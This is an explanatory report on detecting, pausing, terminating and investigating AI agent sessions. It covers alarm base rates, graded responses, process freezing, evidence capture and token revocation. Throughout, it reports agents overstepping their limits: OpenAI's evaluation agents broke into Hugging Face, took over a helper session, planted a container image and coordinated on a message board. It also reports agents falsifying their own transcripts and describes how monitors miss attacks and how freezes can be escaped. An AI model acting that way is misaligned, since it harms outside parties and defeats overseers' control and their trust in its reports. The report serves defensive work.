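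Deleting records sooner reduces these risks but makes slow attacks harder to detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Thirty days of records would cover the three weeks of attacks with the stolen key, but not two steps taken two months apart. An operator can keep credential fingerprints longer than message text, because fingerprints reveal less and a stolen password may work until somebody changes it.

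### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI is trying to detect patterns across sessions without letting its staff read the conversations. Some of its business customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Until now, its safety systems for these customers have checked each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing that examines related interactions together.

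The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems look for misuse and for agents that exceed their authority, for example by continuing after a user has told them to stop. If these systems find a risk, OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal or help an investigation. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

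OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. Its announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates. It also omits where the automated systems decrypt the content and who controls the software there. This matters because a promise that staff can't read the messages is weaker than a guarantee that only the safety check can.

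The design fits hijacking and overreach fairly well, because the customer wants to know what went wrong and has the records to find out. Misuse is harder to handle because, if the customer is the attacker, OpenAI may have only a category and a severity level to act on while the customer holds the evidence. The announcement doesn't explain what would stop that customer from deleting or altering the evidence.

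OpenAI gives coordination across accounts as one reason for the new system but doesn't say whether the system can compare different customers' content. If it can't, OpenAI would see an attack split across several customers' accounts as a few separate signals, with no message text to connect them. An investigation like the one into GTG-1002, which had to map an operation across many accounts, would then depend on whether the customers were willing to hand over their records.

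## When should an alarm pause a session, and when should it end one?

An alarm should usually pause a session, because most alarms are false and a mistaken pause does little harm. Ending the session makes sense when an attack is likely and serious harm could still occur after a pause. Operators can estimate how likely the attack and how serious the harm must be to justify ending a session, but they have to start from how rare attacks are.

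### Why most alarms are false

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed how the rarity of attacks limits any detector. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector recognises all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

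The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, with a detector that has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 9 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision is 9/109, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of sessions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

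Even perfect recall would raise the precision only to 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for π. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey in which agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. The share of sessions with a violation could still be tiny. If every organisation had run 100,000 sessions, a rate of one violation in about 130,000 sessions would be enough to produce the 53% figure.

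The share also varies widely between settings. In OpenAI's July evaluation, about 700 of tens of thousands of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is probably around 1% or more. At 1%, the detector in the example would have 90% precision. An alarm from a hacking test with impossible tasks therefore deserves much more trust than the same alarm from an agent that books meeting rooms.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

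Snowflake has published one of the few counts of what reviewers find when they follow up such alarms. Of the 610 internal sessions its detector flagged, reviewers confirmed 21 as detections, classed 2 as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work.

The confirmed cases make up 3.4% of the total. If all 28 unresolved cases turned out to be real, the share would be 8%. This measures precision for one set of sessions. Snowflake warns against reading it as the detector's accuracy in everyday use, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The figures also don't give a false positive rate, which would require the number of harmless sessions the detector didn't flag.

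Recall is unknown for a similar reason. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed. A lack of complaints about unflagged sessions would be weak evidence that it missed few. In the example with 100,000 sessions, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. Snowflake quotes an accuracy of 98.2% for fast models in its plans for the detector, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of malicious and benign sessions used to measure it.

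Other evidence suggests that 90% recall may be optimistic for difficult attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. A single run can therefore miss an attack that another run would catch. Anthropic had designed these attacks specially, so they don't represent ordinary misconduct.

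Most of Snowflake's false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. The model's confidence poorly predicted which alarms were real. Reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work, whether someone had authorised it and what effect it had. Snowflake's earlier trial on its own security testers suggested that giving the detector this information may be an easier way to raise precision than improving the model.

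### Responses between recording and termination

Because there are so many false alarms, an operator needs responses that do limited damage when an alarm is wrong. The table lists eight responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What happens | Cost if the alarm is false | What an attack can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor stores the alert | Almost none | Everything |
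| Warn | The user or the agent receives a notice | A brief distraction | Everything, if nobody acts on the notice |
| Ask for approval | One action waits for a person | The agent may stand idle | Proceed if the person approves carelessly |
| Refuse one action | The action doesn't run | The agent needs another method | Try another route |
| Slow down | Every action takes longer | The task finishes late | The same harm, later |
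| Narrow access | The agent loses some tools or permissions | Parts of the task may fail | Use whatever access remains |
| Pause | The whole session halts | Work stops until someone resumes it | Continue outside the session |
| Terminate | The session ends and loses its access | Unfinished work may be lost | Continue through other sessions or copied credentials |

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, tested slowing down suspicious programs. Security products of the time could kill programs and cut connections, but administrators seldom let them do so automatically, because a mistake might throw a legitimate user off the network. Somayaji and Forrest wanted a response mild enough that an occasional false alarm wouldn't matter.

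Their system, called pH, watches the system calls of every program on a Linux computer. It learns which calls normally follow one another in each program and counts a call as anomalous if it breaks the pattern. If n of a program's last 128 calls were anomalous, pH delays each further call by

k × 2ⁿ hundredths of a second,

where k is a setting that the administrator chooses. The tests used k = 4. A single anomaly then costs 0.08 seconds per call, which a user would hardly notice. Four anomalies cost 0.64 seconds, and twelve cost nearly three minutes for every call.

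Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a machine. Delays alone effectively stopped one, an attack through the mail program sendmail, by holding it up for at least two hours. The other two, through the remote-login program SSH, still succeeded, but slowly. pH stopped both when it could also refuse a suspect program's requests to start another program. Refusing those requests had no effect on the sendmail attack. Together, the two mild responses dealt with all three attacks, which neither could do alone, though three attacks are a small test.

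The delays sometimes caused problems. A desktop clock and a battery display slowed down when the user moved windows, because this changed how the two programs behaved. When pH delayed the program that controls the screen, the user's whole session could freeze. An operator who slows an agent may cause similar trouble if other software is waiting for the agent's answer.

Somayaji and Forrest expected delays to make an ordinary human intruder lose patience, but an agent can wait for hours. Delaying an agent would help mainly by giving a slower monitor or a person more time to examine the session, an advantage that Somayaji and Forrest also mention. A one-minute delay before every upload would barely slow an overnight task. The same delay before an agent deletes a database would help only if somebody used that minute to intervene.

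### Offering a safe alternative

Another mild response is to refuse an action and suggest an acceptable way to continue. The Finnish outlet ETN reports that in experiments by the security company Check Point, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without any defence. Check Point ran the experiments in a research setting, not on a commercial product, and ETN gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

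Published research supports the general idea. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) track which data each of an agent's actions draws on and check those data flows against written rules. When an action breaks a rule, the agent receives feedback specific to that rule and situation. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded and the agent completed more tasks than with no defence. One likely reason is that a successful attack also distracts the agent from its task.

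*LEANGUARD* found that giving agents feedback instead of a bare refusal reduced the number of times they repeated a blocked call and raised task success for four of the five models tested. It also introduces a repair method that searches for a similar action that the rules allow, without asking the model. Even without feedback or repair, refusing individual actions can preserve most of an agent's usefulness. *StepGuard* reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 percentage points.

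Feedback suits an agent that is trying to do legitimate work, but it also shows a hostile user which rule to avoid and could encourage a persistent agent to keep looking for a way through. *ToolSafe* found that feedback made agents' outputs more varied, and interprets this as a search for safe and helpful options. More varied attempts could just as well include new ways round a restriction, so the monitor should count the refusals that follow feedback and pause the session when they accumulate.

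Check Point recommends steering agents that overreach and immediately stopping agents that an outsider has hijacked. It considers overreach much more common. This advice is sensible once the cause is known, but until then, pausing the session is a reasonable response to either problem.

### How likely an attack has to be

Let p be the probability that a session is an attack, given the evidence so far. If the session is harmless, intervening wastes an amount C, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay to the work. If it is an attack, intervening prevents harm worth L. The expected waste is (1 − p)C and the expected benefit is pL, so intervening is worthwhile when

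pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

If an attack would cause $50,000 in preventable harm and a mistaken pause costs $200, the operator should pause any session whose probability of being an attack is above 200/50,200, or 0.4%. If a mistaken termination costs $5,000 because the agent loses several hours of work, termination is better than doing nothing only when that probability is above 5,000/55,000, or 9.1%.

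The alarms in the earlier example had a precision of about 8%, which lies between these limits. Pausing all 109 flagged sessions would waste about $20,000 on harmless ones and prevent $450,000 of harm. Ending them all would prevent the same harm but waste about $500,000, so the operator would lose less by ignoring the alarms than by ending the sessions.

That 8% is an average over all flagged sessions, and some will be far more suspicious than others. An operator whose detector produces a score can apply the limits to each session separately. In the road-spending example, the sequential test gave a corrected score of 480. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, a score of 480 means a 4.6% probability that the session is an attack, which is high enough to pause the session but too low to end it.

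The least certain number is usually L. An agent in an isolated test environment might put only $500 at risk, so the $200 pause is worthwhile only above a probability of 29%. With $5 million at risk, the limit falls to 0.004%. The same alarm can therefore justify a log entry in one system and an immediate pause in another. L should also include harm to outsiders. An operator that counted only its own losses would have underestimated what was at stake in the Hugging Face intrusion.

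L covers only the harm that the operator can still prevent, so it shrinks as an attack proceeds. Once the agent in the road-spending session has copied the whole database, a pause achieves little, however strong the evidence. Waiting for proof raises p but may lower L faster. C also changes during a session. For example, Check Point notes that an abrupt stop may leave a software migration half finished. If the alarm is weak, it may be better to let the agent finish the current step before pausing it.

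### When termination is better than a pause

The 9.1% limit compares termination with doing nothing. An operator can normally pause instead, and the pause already prevents most of the harm. Termination then gains only R, the harm that would remain possible after a pause, while a mistake costs an extra $4,800. It is the better choice when

p > 4,800/(4,800 + R).

The table applies this to three invented situations.

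| Situation after a pause | Harm still possible (R) | Terminate above |
|---|---|---|
| The session is isolated and holds no working credentials | $500 | 91% |
| Another session might use a password that the agent copied | $5,000 | 49% |
| The user directs the attack and can resume it at once | $50,000 | 9% |

In most cases, the operator should pause a session when the evidence is weak, since a reviewer can still terminate it later. Termination can't be undone, so the operator should terminate only after a review finds that an attack is likely.

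Withdrawing the agent's credentials during the pause reduces R and so weakens the case for termination. Few organisations seem able to do this quickly, partly because other services may depend on the same credential. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) describes a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks that found an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials and similar secrets. If an operator takes that long, a pause may leave much of the danger in place.

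The operator also has to decide how much to stop. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. A wider stop does more damage if it is a mistake, but a narrower one may not prevent most of the harm. Pausing one session in July would have achieved little once its credentials were on a message board that hundreds of other agents were reading. Evidence that sessions are cooperating is therefore a good reason to stop the whole group.

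### People and machine speed

A person can judge context that a detector lacks, but a review usually takes longer than an attack. If the monitor sends an alert and lets the session run, the agent can keep acting during the review. Pausing the session first means that a slow review delays the work but does not increase the harm. The 0.4% limit and the speed of agents both favour letting software pause a session automatically and leaving termination to a person.

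Many new products leave even the first step to people. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that an authorised administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch, which then stops the agent and keeps it from starting again. A competing product from Trust3 AI can also act by itself when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, argues that stopping an agent is the easy part and that defenders struggle to identify the right one in time. The base rates support him, since even a switch that works perfectly is of little use to someone facing a hundred false alarms.

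People also stop taking alarms seriously when most are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the example above, 92% are false. He also cites old advice that burglars should strike during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker who can trigger harmless alerts at will may be able to wear down an agent system's reviewers in the same way.

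Reviewers' workload makes this worse. If the 100,000 sessions in the example all ran on one day and each of the 109 alarms took half an hour to review, the operator would need about seven reviewers working full shifts. With fewer reviewers, paused sessions would queue, the cost of a mistaken pause would rise well above $200, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve whatever was waiting. Check Point warns that users may look for ways around a safeguard that interrupts them too often.

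Who can resume a paused session should depend on who might have caused the alarm. The user is a sensible choice when the agent has misread a task, because the user knows what the task was. When the evidence also fits misuse by the user, someone else has to decide, preferably someone responsible for the systems the agent reached. The agent shouldn't be able to approve resuming its own session, directly or through a sub-agent.

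Resuming also requires more than fixing the weakness the agent used, as OpenAI's restart of its hacking evaluations on 7 July showed. After the intrusion, OpenAI decided on restarts separately for each workload, restricting the workload's environment and network and checking its prompts and monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking evaluations to run again.

### OpenAI's rules after the intrusion

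OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 sets deadlines for its research systems based on some of these principles. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

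The pausing rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, setting the formula's limit for p close to zero. This is reasonable for research evaluations, where a mistaken pause delays an experiment but an escape could harm people outside the company. A business whose customers are waiting for its agents would have a larger C and might choose a less strict rule.

The rules would probably have made a difference in the case of the 19 July alert. Even if staff had used both half-hours in full, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before agents read the stored secrets and more than four hours before responders began to stop the runs.

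The rule's effect on the alert of 27 June is harder to predict. Responders could not have shown that the alert was false, given what they had already seen agents do in Artifactory, so a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But the report doesn't define "false", and staff might apply it to an alert when the hacking activity comes from a test of hacking. OpenAI is working on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which should leave less room for that interpretation. It has not published how often staff have paused an activity under the new rules, or how often they decided not to.

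### What other organisations do

Automatic intervention is still unusual. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% said they require a person to approve the action, 24% require it to be logged, and only 11% block it automatically. The Cloud Security Alliance also reports from this survey that 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier actions, and 13% run agents fully autonomously.

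These answers describe policy as respondents understood it before the summer's incidents, and some firms may have changed their rules since. They also don't show whether a policy works, because a firm can require approval for out-of-scope actions and still fail to recognise most of them.

The small share of firms that block actions automatically seems less worrying given that 38% ask a person for approval. An action does no harm while it waits for approval, and because many alarms are false, firms have good reason to want a person's judgement before they stop useful work. Logging alone is much harder to defend. If refusing one out-of-scope action costs $5 of an agent's time and could prevent $50,000 of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.01%.

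## How is a session stopped completely without destroying evidence?

To stop a session completely, an operator has to halt the model and end any programs, accounts and access that would otherwise stay active. Killing everything at once is fast, but it destroys evidence that exists only in the machine's memory. The operator can usually preserve this evidence by freezing the agent's processes and copying their memory before killing them.

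### Why the stop has to come from outside the agent

Telling an agent to stop is the simplest method, but it works only if the model reads the message and follows it. That is doubtful when someone has hijacked the agent or when its training makes it try again after every refusal. An agent that does stop by itself may stop too late. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, cites a Gemini agent that got internet access during a security test because of a configuration error. It recognised the mistake and stopped only after it had entered three real systems.

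OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the systems meant to control them. On 19 July, an agent in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation shut down the test environment's helper session and replaced it with its own. Any stop command that relied on that helper would have passed through software the agent controlled.

Assaraf recommends an enforcement point between the agent and its tools that checks every proposed action and keeps unrestricted credentials away from the agent. An operator can also use it to refuse every call from a session. The operating system can halt programs that are already running, even if they don't respond. Both controls need an administrator's account that the agent can't access.

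Switching off the model alone can leave the agent's commands running. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, while its commands run on another machine, so a download that the agent started can continue after the model stops.

### What can outlive the model

The security company Sysdig reports that the operating system runs about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The figure comes from early use of Sysdig's own product, but it makes sense that one command can start several programs. Ending only the program named in the log would miss the others.

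| What remains | Why it continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes | A program can keep running after its parent ends | Killing the whole group of processes |
| Sub-agents | Each makes its own model calls, perhaps on another machine | Refusing calls from every sub-agent and killing its processes |
| Scheduled jobs | The system's scheduler starts them later | Copying the job as evidence, then deleting it |
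| New accounts | The service stores them in its own user list | Disabling the account and ending its open logins |
| Copied keys | They work for anyone who has a copy | Replacing the key at the service that accepts it |
| Valid tokens | Services accept them until they expire or the issuer cancels them | Revocation or expiry |
| Requests already sent | Another system has accepted them | Cancelling the request there, or reversing its effect |

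Some of these may be on machines that belong to someone else. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's workers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. If OpenAI had killed every process on its own machines, the script would have kept running, and anyone who could write to the dataset could have sent it commands. Only Hugging Face could stop the script on its workers, so an operator whose agent has reached other organisations has to warn them quickly.

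### A stopping sequence

Suppose that nobody acts on the alarm in the invented road-spending session until 10:11. By then, the agent has logged in as the finance administrator and is downloading the portal's database. The operator could stop it in six steps:

1. **Refuse new tool calls.** The enforcement point rejects all calls from the session and its sub-agents. The download continues, because it is already running.
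2. **Cut network access.** A firewall outside the agent's machine blocks its traffic, which halts the download. The operator keeps one route open for collecting logs.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The portal's staff cancel the administrator's token and suspend the agent's own read-only account.
4. **Freeze the processes.** The operating system suspends the agent's programs where they are.
5. **Copy memory and disk.** The copies preserve the running programs, their open connections and the part of the database that has arrived.
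6. **Terminate.** The operating system kills the frozen processes. The operator then removes any jobs or accounts that the agent created.

An operator should stop the agent's tool calls before revoking any credentials, because a persistent agent may treat a failed login as a fault to repair. Sysdig's researchers describe a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed a login failure in 31 seconds. If the operator revokes one key while the agent still has its tools, the agent might just look for another key.

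Software can carry out the first four steps within seconds. An operator working by hand could take much longer, and the agent would keep any access the operator had not yet removed.

### Freezing processes in Linux

Linux can manage a set of processes together as a control group, and a container's processes normally belong to one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes a switch that freezes a group and all the groups below it, stopping every process in them until the group is unfrozen. Freezing may take a moment, so the operator should wait for the kernel to signal that it has finished before making copies.

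Linux also has ordinary signals for stopping and continuing a program, but programs can detect them. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer*, a user stops and continues a command shell running inside another shell, and both shells exit. The freezer hides the interruption from the programs it suspends, although a program might still detect afterwards that something happened, from a clock jump or a dropped connection.

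A process moved out of a frozen group starts running again. Moving it requires special permissions, but an agent that has taken full control of the machine, as two of OpenAI's agents did in July, would have them and could use them through a helper program outside the group. In that situation, the operator should pause the whole virtual machine from the computer that hosts it.

The other weakness is that a control group covers only one machine. Sub-agents on other machines keep running until the operator freezes them too, which requires a list of where they are.

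The kernel can also kill every process in a group in a single operation. This includes processes that start during the kill, which an operator working through a list of process numbers could miss. The kernel can kill a frozen process without letting it run again, so the attack can't continue in the meantime.

### Copying the evidence

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with what disappears fastest. Processor registers and caches come first, followed by memory and the lists of processes and network connections, temporary files, the disk, remote logs, records of the equipment and network layout, and finally archived backups. The guidelines also advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, partly because an attacker may have changed the shutdown programs to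 destroy evidence.

For an agent, memory may hold decrypted passwords, half-finished commands and the latest part of the conversation with the model. Under an arrangement such as Zero Data Retention, there may be no other copy of that conversation. The order is only a guide, because a remote log that another company deletes after an hour is more urgent to save than a disk that nobody is going to erase.

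Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, can save a copy of a running container, called a checkpoint. Another machine can restore the copy and continue from exactly the same point, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*. The feature is still in beta but has been enabled by default since version 1.30. The checkpoint contains the memory of every process and, depending on the container software, any files changed since the container started. Attached storage needs a separate copy. CRIU, the open-source project that supplies the copying software, notes that investigators can use a checkpoint to examine a program's memory, open files and network connections.

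The Kubernetes proposal *Forensic Container Checkpointing* aims to let investigators study a copy of a container without the attacker noticing, so the original keeps running after the checkpoint. This suits quiet observation, but during an attack it gives the agent more time. The feature also copies one container at a time, so related containers can change between copies. The developers suggest that a future version should freeze the whole group first. Until then, operators can freeze the group themselves, but they should test beforehand whether their container software can checkpoint frozen processes.

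Copying time depends on how much memory the container uses. At an assumed 500 megabytes per second, copying 8 gigabytes takes 16 seconds. The default time limit is two minutes, enough for about 60 gigabytes at that speed. Containers that use a graphics processor are harder to copy, because the copying software needs an add-on for each type of device. When Kubernetes' developers wrote the proposal, only AMD's processors had one. Most agents don't need a graphics processor in their container, because the model runs elsewhere, but an agent that trains models would. In the developers' experience, checkpoints on a given system tend to work either always or never, so a single test in advance should show whether they will work.

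A checkpoint can become a security problem because it includes any passwords and encryption keys that were in memory, and whoever owns the file can read them. This is another reason to revoke credentials before copying. A restored copy needs to run in isolation, or it might carry on with the attack. Restoring the container doesn't restore the model, and if investigators let the agent continue, the model may choose a different next step.

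### Revoking credentials

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. An authorisation server gives the program an access token for using other services, and often a refresh token that the program can exchange for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines a standard way to cancel both kinds of token. The program sends the token to the authorisation server, which invalidates it immediately. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

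The standard is better suited to a user logging out than to an emergency. Only the program that received the token can request its revocation, and a responder may not know the token's value. The server also reports success when the token is invalid, so a request with a mistyped token looks like a completed revocation. Responders should confirm that the service now rejects the real token.

A larger problem is that some services accept tokens without checking them with the authorisation server. A self-contained access token carries the account's details, an expiry time and a digital signature. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key and accepts the token if the signature is valid. A cancelled token therefore keeps working until it expires, unless the service receives separate notice of the cancellation. Other systems use tokens that only refer to a record at the authorisation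 server. The service must look up that record for every request, so a cancelled token fails at the next request once the servers have updated one another.

The lifetime of self-contained tokens therefore determines how long an agent's access can last after the stop. If tokens last 15 minutes and the operator revokes one at a random moment, the token works for another seven and a half minutes on average and 15 at most. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents got Artifactory to issue tokens valid for a year. If a service checked such a token only by its signature, the operator could not simply wait for it to expire and would have to block the account at the service, distribute a list of cancelled tokens or replace the signing key.

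Replacing the signing key invalidates every token signed with it once all services stop accepting the old key. This also disrupts harmless sessions, but it is necessary if an agent may have copied the key. OpenAI found this when a later group of agents regained access with a leftover key.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard from February, proposes a request that would suit incidents better. A security tool could ask an authorisation server to cancel all of a user's tokens and require a new login, without knowing the tokens. Cancelling access tokens would still be optional, though, and a successful reply would mean only that revocation had begun. Servers could send a notice when they had finished. If an agent uses its user's account, the request would also log the user out everywhere, so an agent with its own identity is easier to cut off.

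### When the steps conflict

Freezing a process avoids the main dilemma, which is whether to kill it at once or let it continue to do harm while its memory is copied. If freezing isn't available and the agent is deleting customer records, the operator should kill the process and accept the loss of evidence. Waiting may not preserve the evidence anyway. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July records that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs. It doesn't specify who deleted them, but the timing suggests that the agents did.

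Cutting the network can also destroy evidence. Brezinski and Killalea warn of "deadman switches", programs that erase files when they lose their connection. An operator who suspects one should freeze the processes before cutting the network, because a frozen program can't erase anything. The operator still needs to cut the network, because the operating system may keep sending data that the program handed over before the freeze.

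Revocation is harder to time when an outside attacker has copies of the keys. The first failed login may alert the attacker, who could then switch to another key or wipe a machine that responders haven't found. Identifying all the affected credentials and cancelling them together is better, provided this takes only minutes. Leaving a production key active for a day to stay hidden would rarely be worth the risk. With overreach there may be no outside attacker, but agents that share a message board, as OpenAI's did, could warn one another after a failed login.

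A frozen process can interfere with other people's work too. If the agent was changing records in a database, the database may keep those records locked while the agent is frozen. An administrator can save a list of activity on the agent's connection and then end the connection from the database's side, which normally cancels the unfinished change.

Responders can't settle all of this during an attack. Brezinski and Killalea recommend testing the procedure in advance and automating it where possible. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST (2025) describes it as making incident response part of an organisation's wider management of cybersecurity risk. For agents, that means choosing the order of the steps for each type of system before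 it goes into use. A payments agent may need its credentials revoked first, while an agent in an isolated test can stay frozen for hours.

### How long a complete stop takes

OpenAI's response in July shows how long stopping can take, although its responders were stopping a large evaluation rather than a single session. An administrator account that an agent had created on the afternoon of 19 July remained until 00:55 UTC the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began to stop the runs. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, four days before it shut down the leftover version from the same family.

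The timeline doesn't give the time the last ExploitGym run ended, so it can't show how quickly OpenAI could halt an agent after deciding to. The later dates suggest that finding everything took much longer than stopping what responders already knew about. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task.

### Resuming the work

If the alarm was false, the operator can restore the agent's access and unfreeze the session. Resuming a session after a real attack is risky because the agent might continue the attack. Its context still contains whatever led to the attack, such as a planted instruction or a plan to get round a refusal.

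Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the later context, but it doesn't reverse anything outside the container. If the agent sent an invoice at 10:06 and the operator restores a copy from 10:05, the agent has no record of the invoice and may send it again. A new session is usually better. It should start with a corrected task and a list of completed work, but without any notes that the old session saved to long-term memory.

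Before a restart, someone should confirm that everything in the earlier table is gone and that the cause no longer applies, and should also check the new session's software. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image (the package of files from which a container starts) in Artifactory's cache with one of their own. Starting or restarting a container from that image could have run the agents' code automatically, even after an operator had killed the agents. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

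OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage, rather than rely on removing the footholds it had found. Rebuilding is slower, but it is sensible when agents have had administrator access, because they could have hidden something that responders missed. It also erases evidence, so responders have to copy that evidence first.

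The restarted agent should receive new credentials with only the access its task requires, not a replacement for a key it was never meant to have. In the road-spending example, the finance administrator needs a new token, while the agent needs only its read-only account. The operator should issue new keys after the clean-up, because a program left behind could steal keys issued earlier.

### Reversing what the agent did

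Some effects are easy to reverse. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect only when the program commits it. If the agent stops before the commit, the database can discard the changes. After the commit, the operator may need to compensate for them with a new action, such as a refund.

| Effect | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Database change not yet committed | Discard it | Usually nothing |
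| Edited or deleted file | Restore a backup | The loss of any work since the backup |
| Completed payment | Request a refund | Fees, delay and perhaps a refusal |
| Wider permissions | Restore the old setting | Anything people or programs did with the extra access |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the original |
| Data copied outside | Replace any keys in it and warn those affected | The copy |

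Stopping a session can leave the outcome of a request unknown. Suppose the operator freezes an agent just after it has asked a bank to pay a supplier and before the reply arrives. The next session may pay twice if it assumes the payment failed, or leave the supplier unpaid if it assumes the payment succeeded. Someone has to check the bank's records to find out what happened. A unique number on each request also helps, because the bank can recognise a repeated request and decline to pay again.

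A change that looks reversible may already have had effects that cannot be undone. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request. Nobody merged the change, and somebody later closed the request and deleted the branch. By then, the change had triggered the repository's automated checks, which ran code that contacted an outside address. Restoring the repository could not undo that contact or recover the copies of the code that agents had already downloaded.

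Before the agent acts, Assaraf's approach sorts the action by what it can change. Approved read-only queries run automatically, reversible changes get stricter checks, and irreversible or far-reaching actions wait for a person. Queries that return secrets belong with the irreversible actions, because a password can't be taken back once somebody else has received it. Before a reversible change, the enforcement point can save the old value or file so that responders can restore it.

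## What must the forensic record contain, and what makes it trustworthy?

A forensic record must let someone who wasn't there establish what the agent did, in what order and on whose authority. It needs protection against later changes. Investigators also need at least one independent record to compare it with, because an unaltered log can still contain false entries. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation falsified some of the results in their own transcripts.

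### The fields an investigator needs

A monitor only has to decide whether to intervene, but an investigator has to explain what happened and who was responsible. The table lists the information an investigator needs, with examples from the invented road-spending session.

| What to record | The question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including later changes | What did someone ask the agent to do, and within what limits? | Add up spending from the published tables |
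| Model and configuration version | Which model ran, with which tools, settings and safeguards? | The model's exact version and its list of tools |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | What did the agent try, and what came back? | A request for an unpublished table, and the refusal |
| Identities and delegations | Who acted, and on whose behalf? | The session's number and the analyst who started it |
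| Credential identifiers | Which key gave access? | A fingerprint of the finance administrator's token |
| Policy decisions | Which rule allowed or refused the action? | The portal's permission rule at 10:02 |
| Monitor outputs | What did the detector report, and when? | A score of 480 after the login at 10:07 |
| Human approvals | Who let the session continue, and what did they know? | Nobody approved the login |
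| Clock source | How do times on different systems compare? | The portal's clock runs two minutes slow |
| Environment snapshots | What did the agent find around it? | Permissions on the other team's folder |

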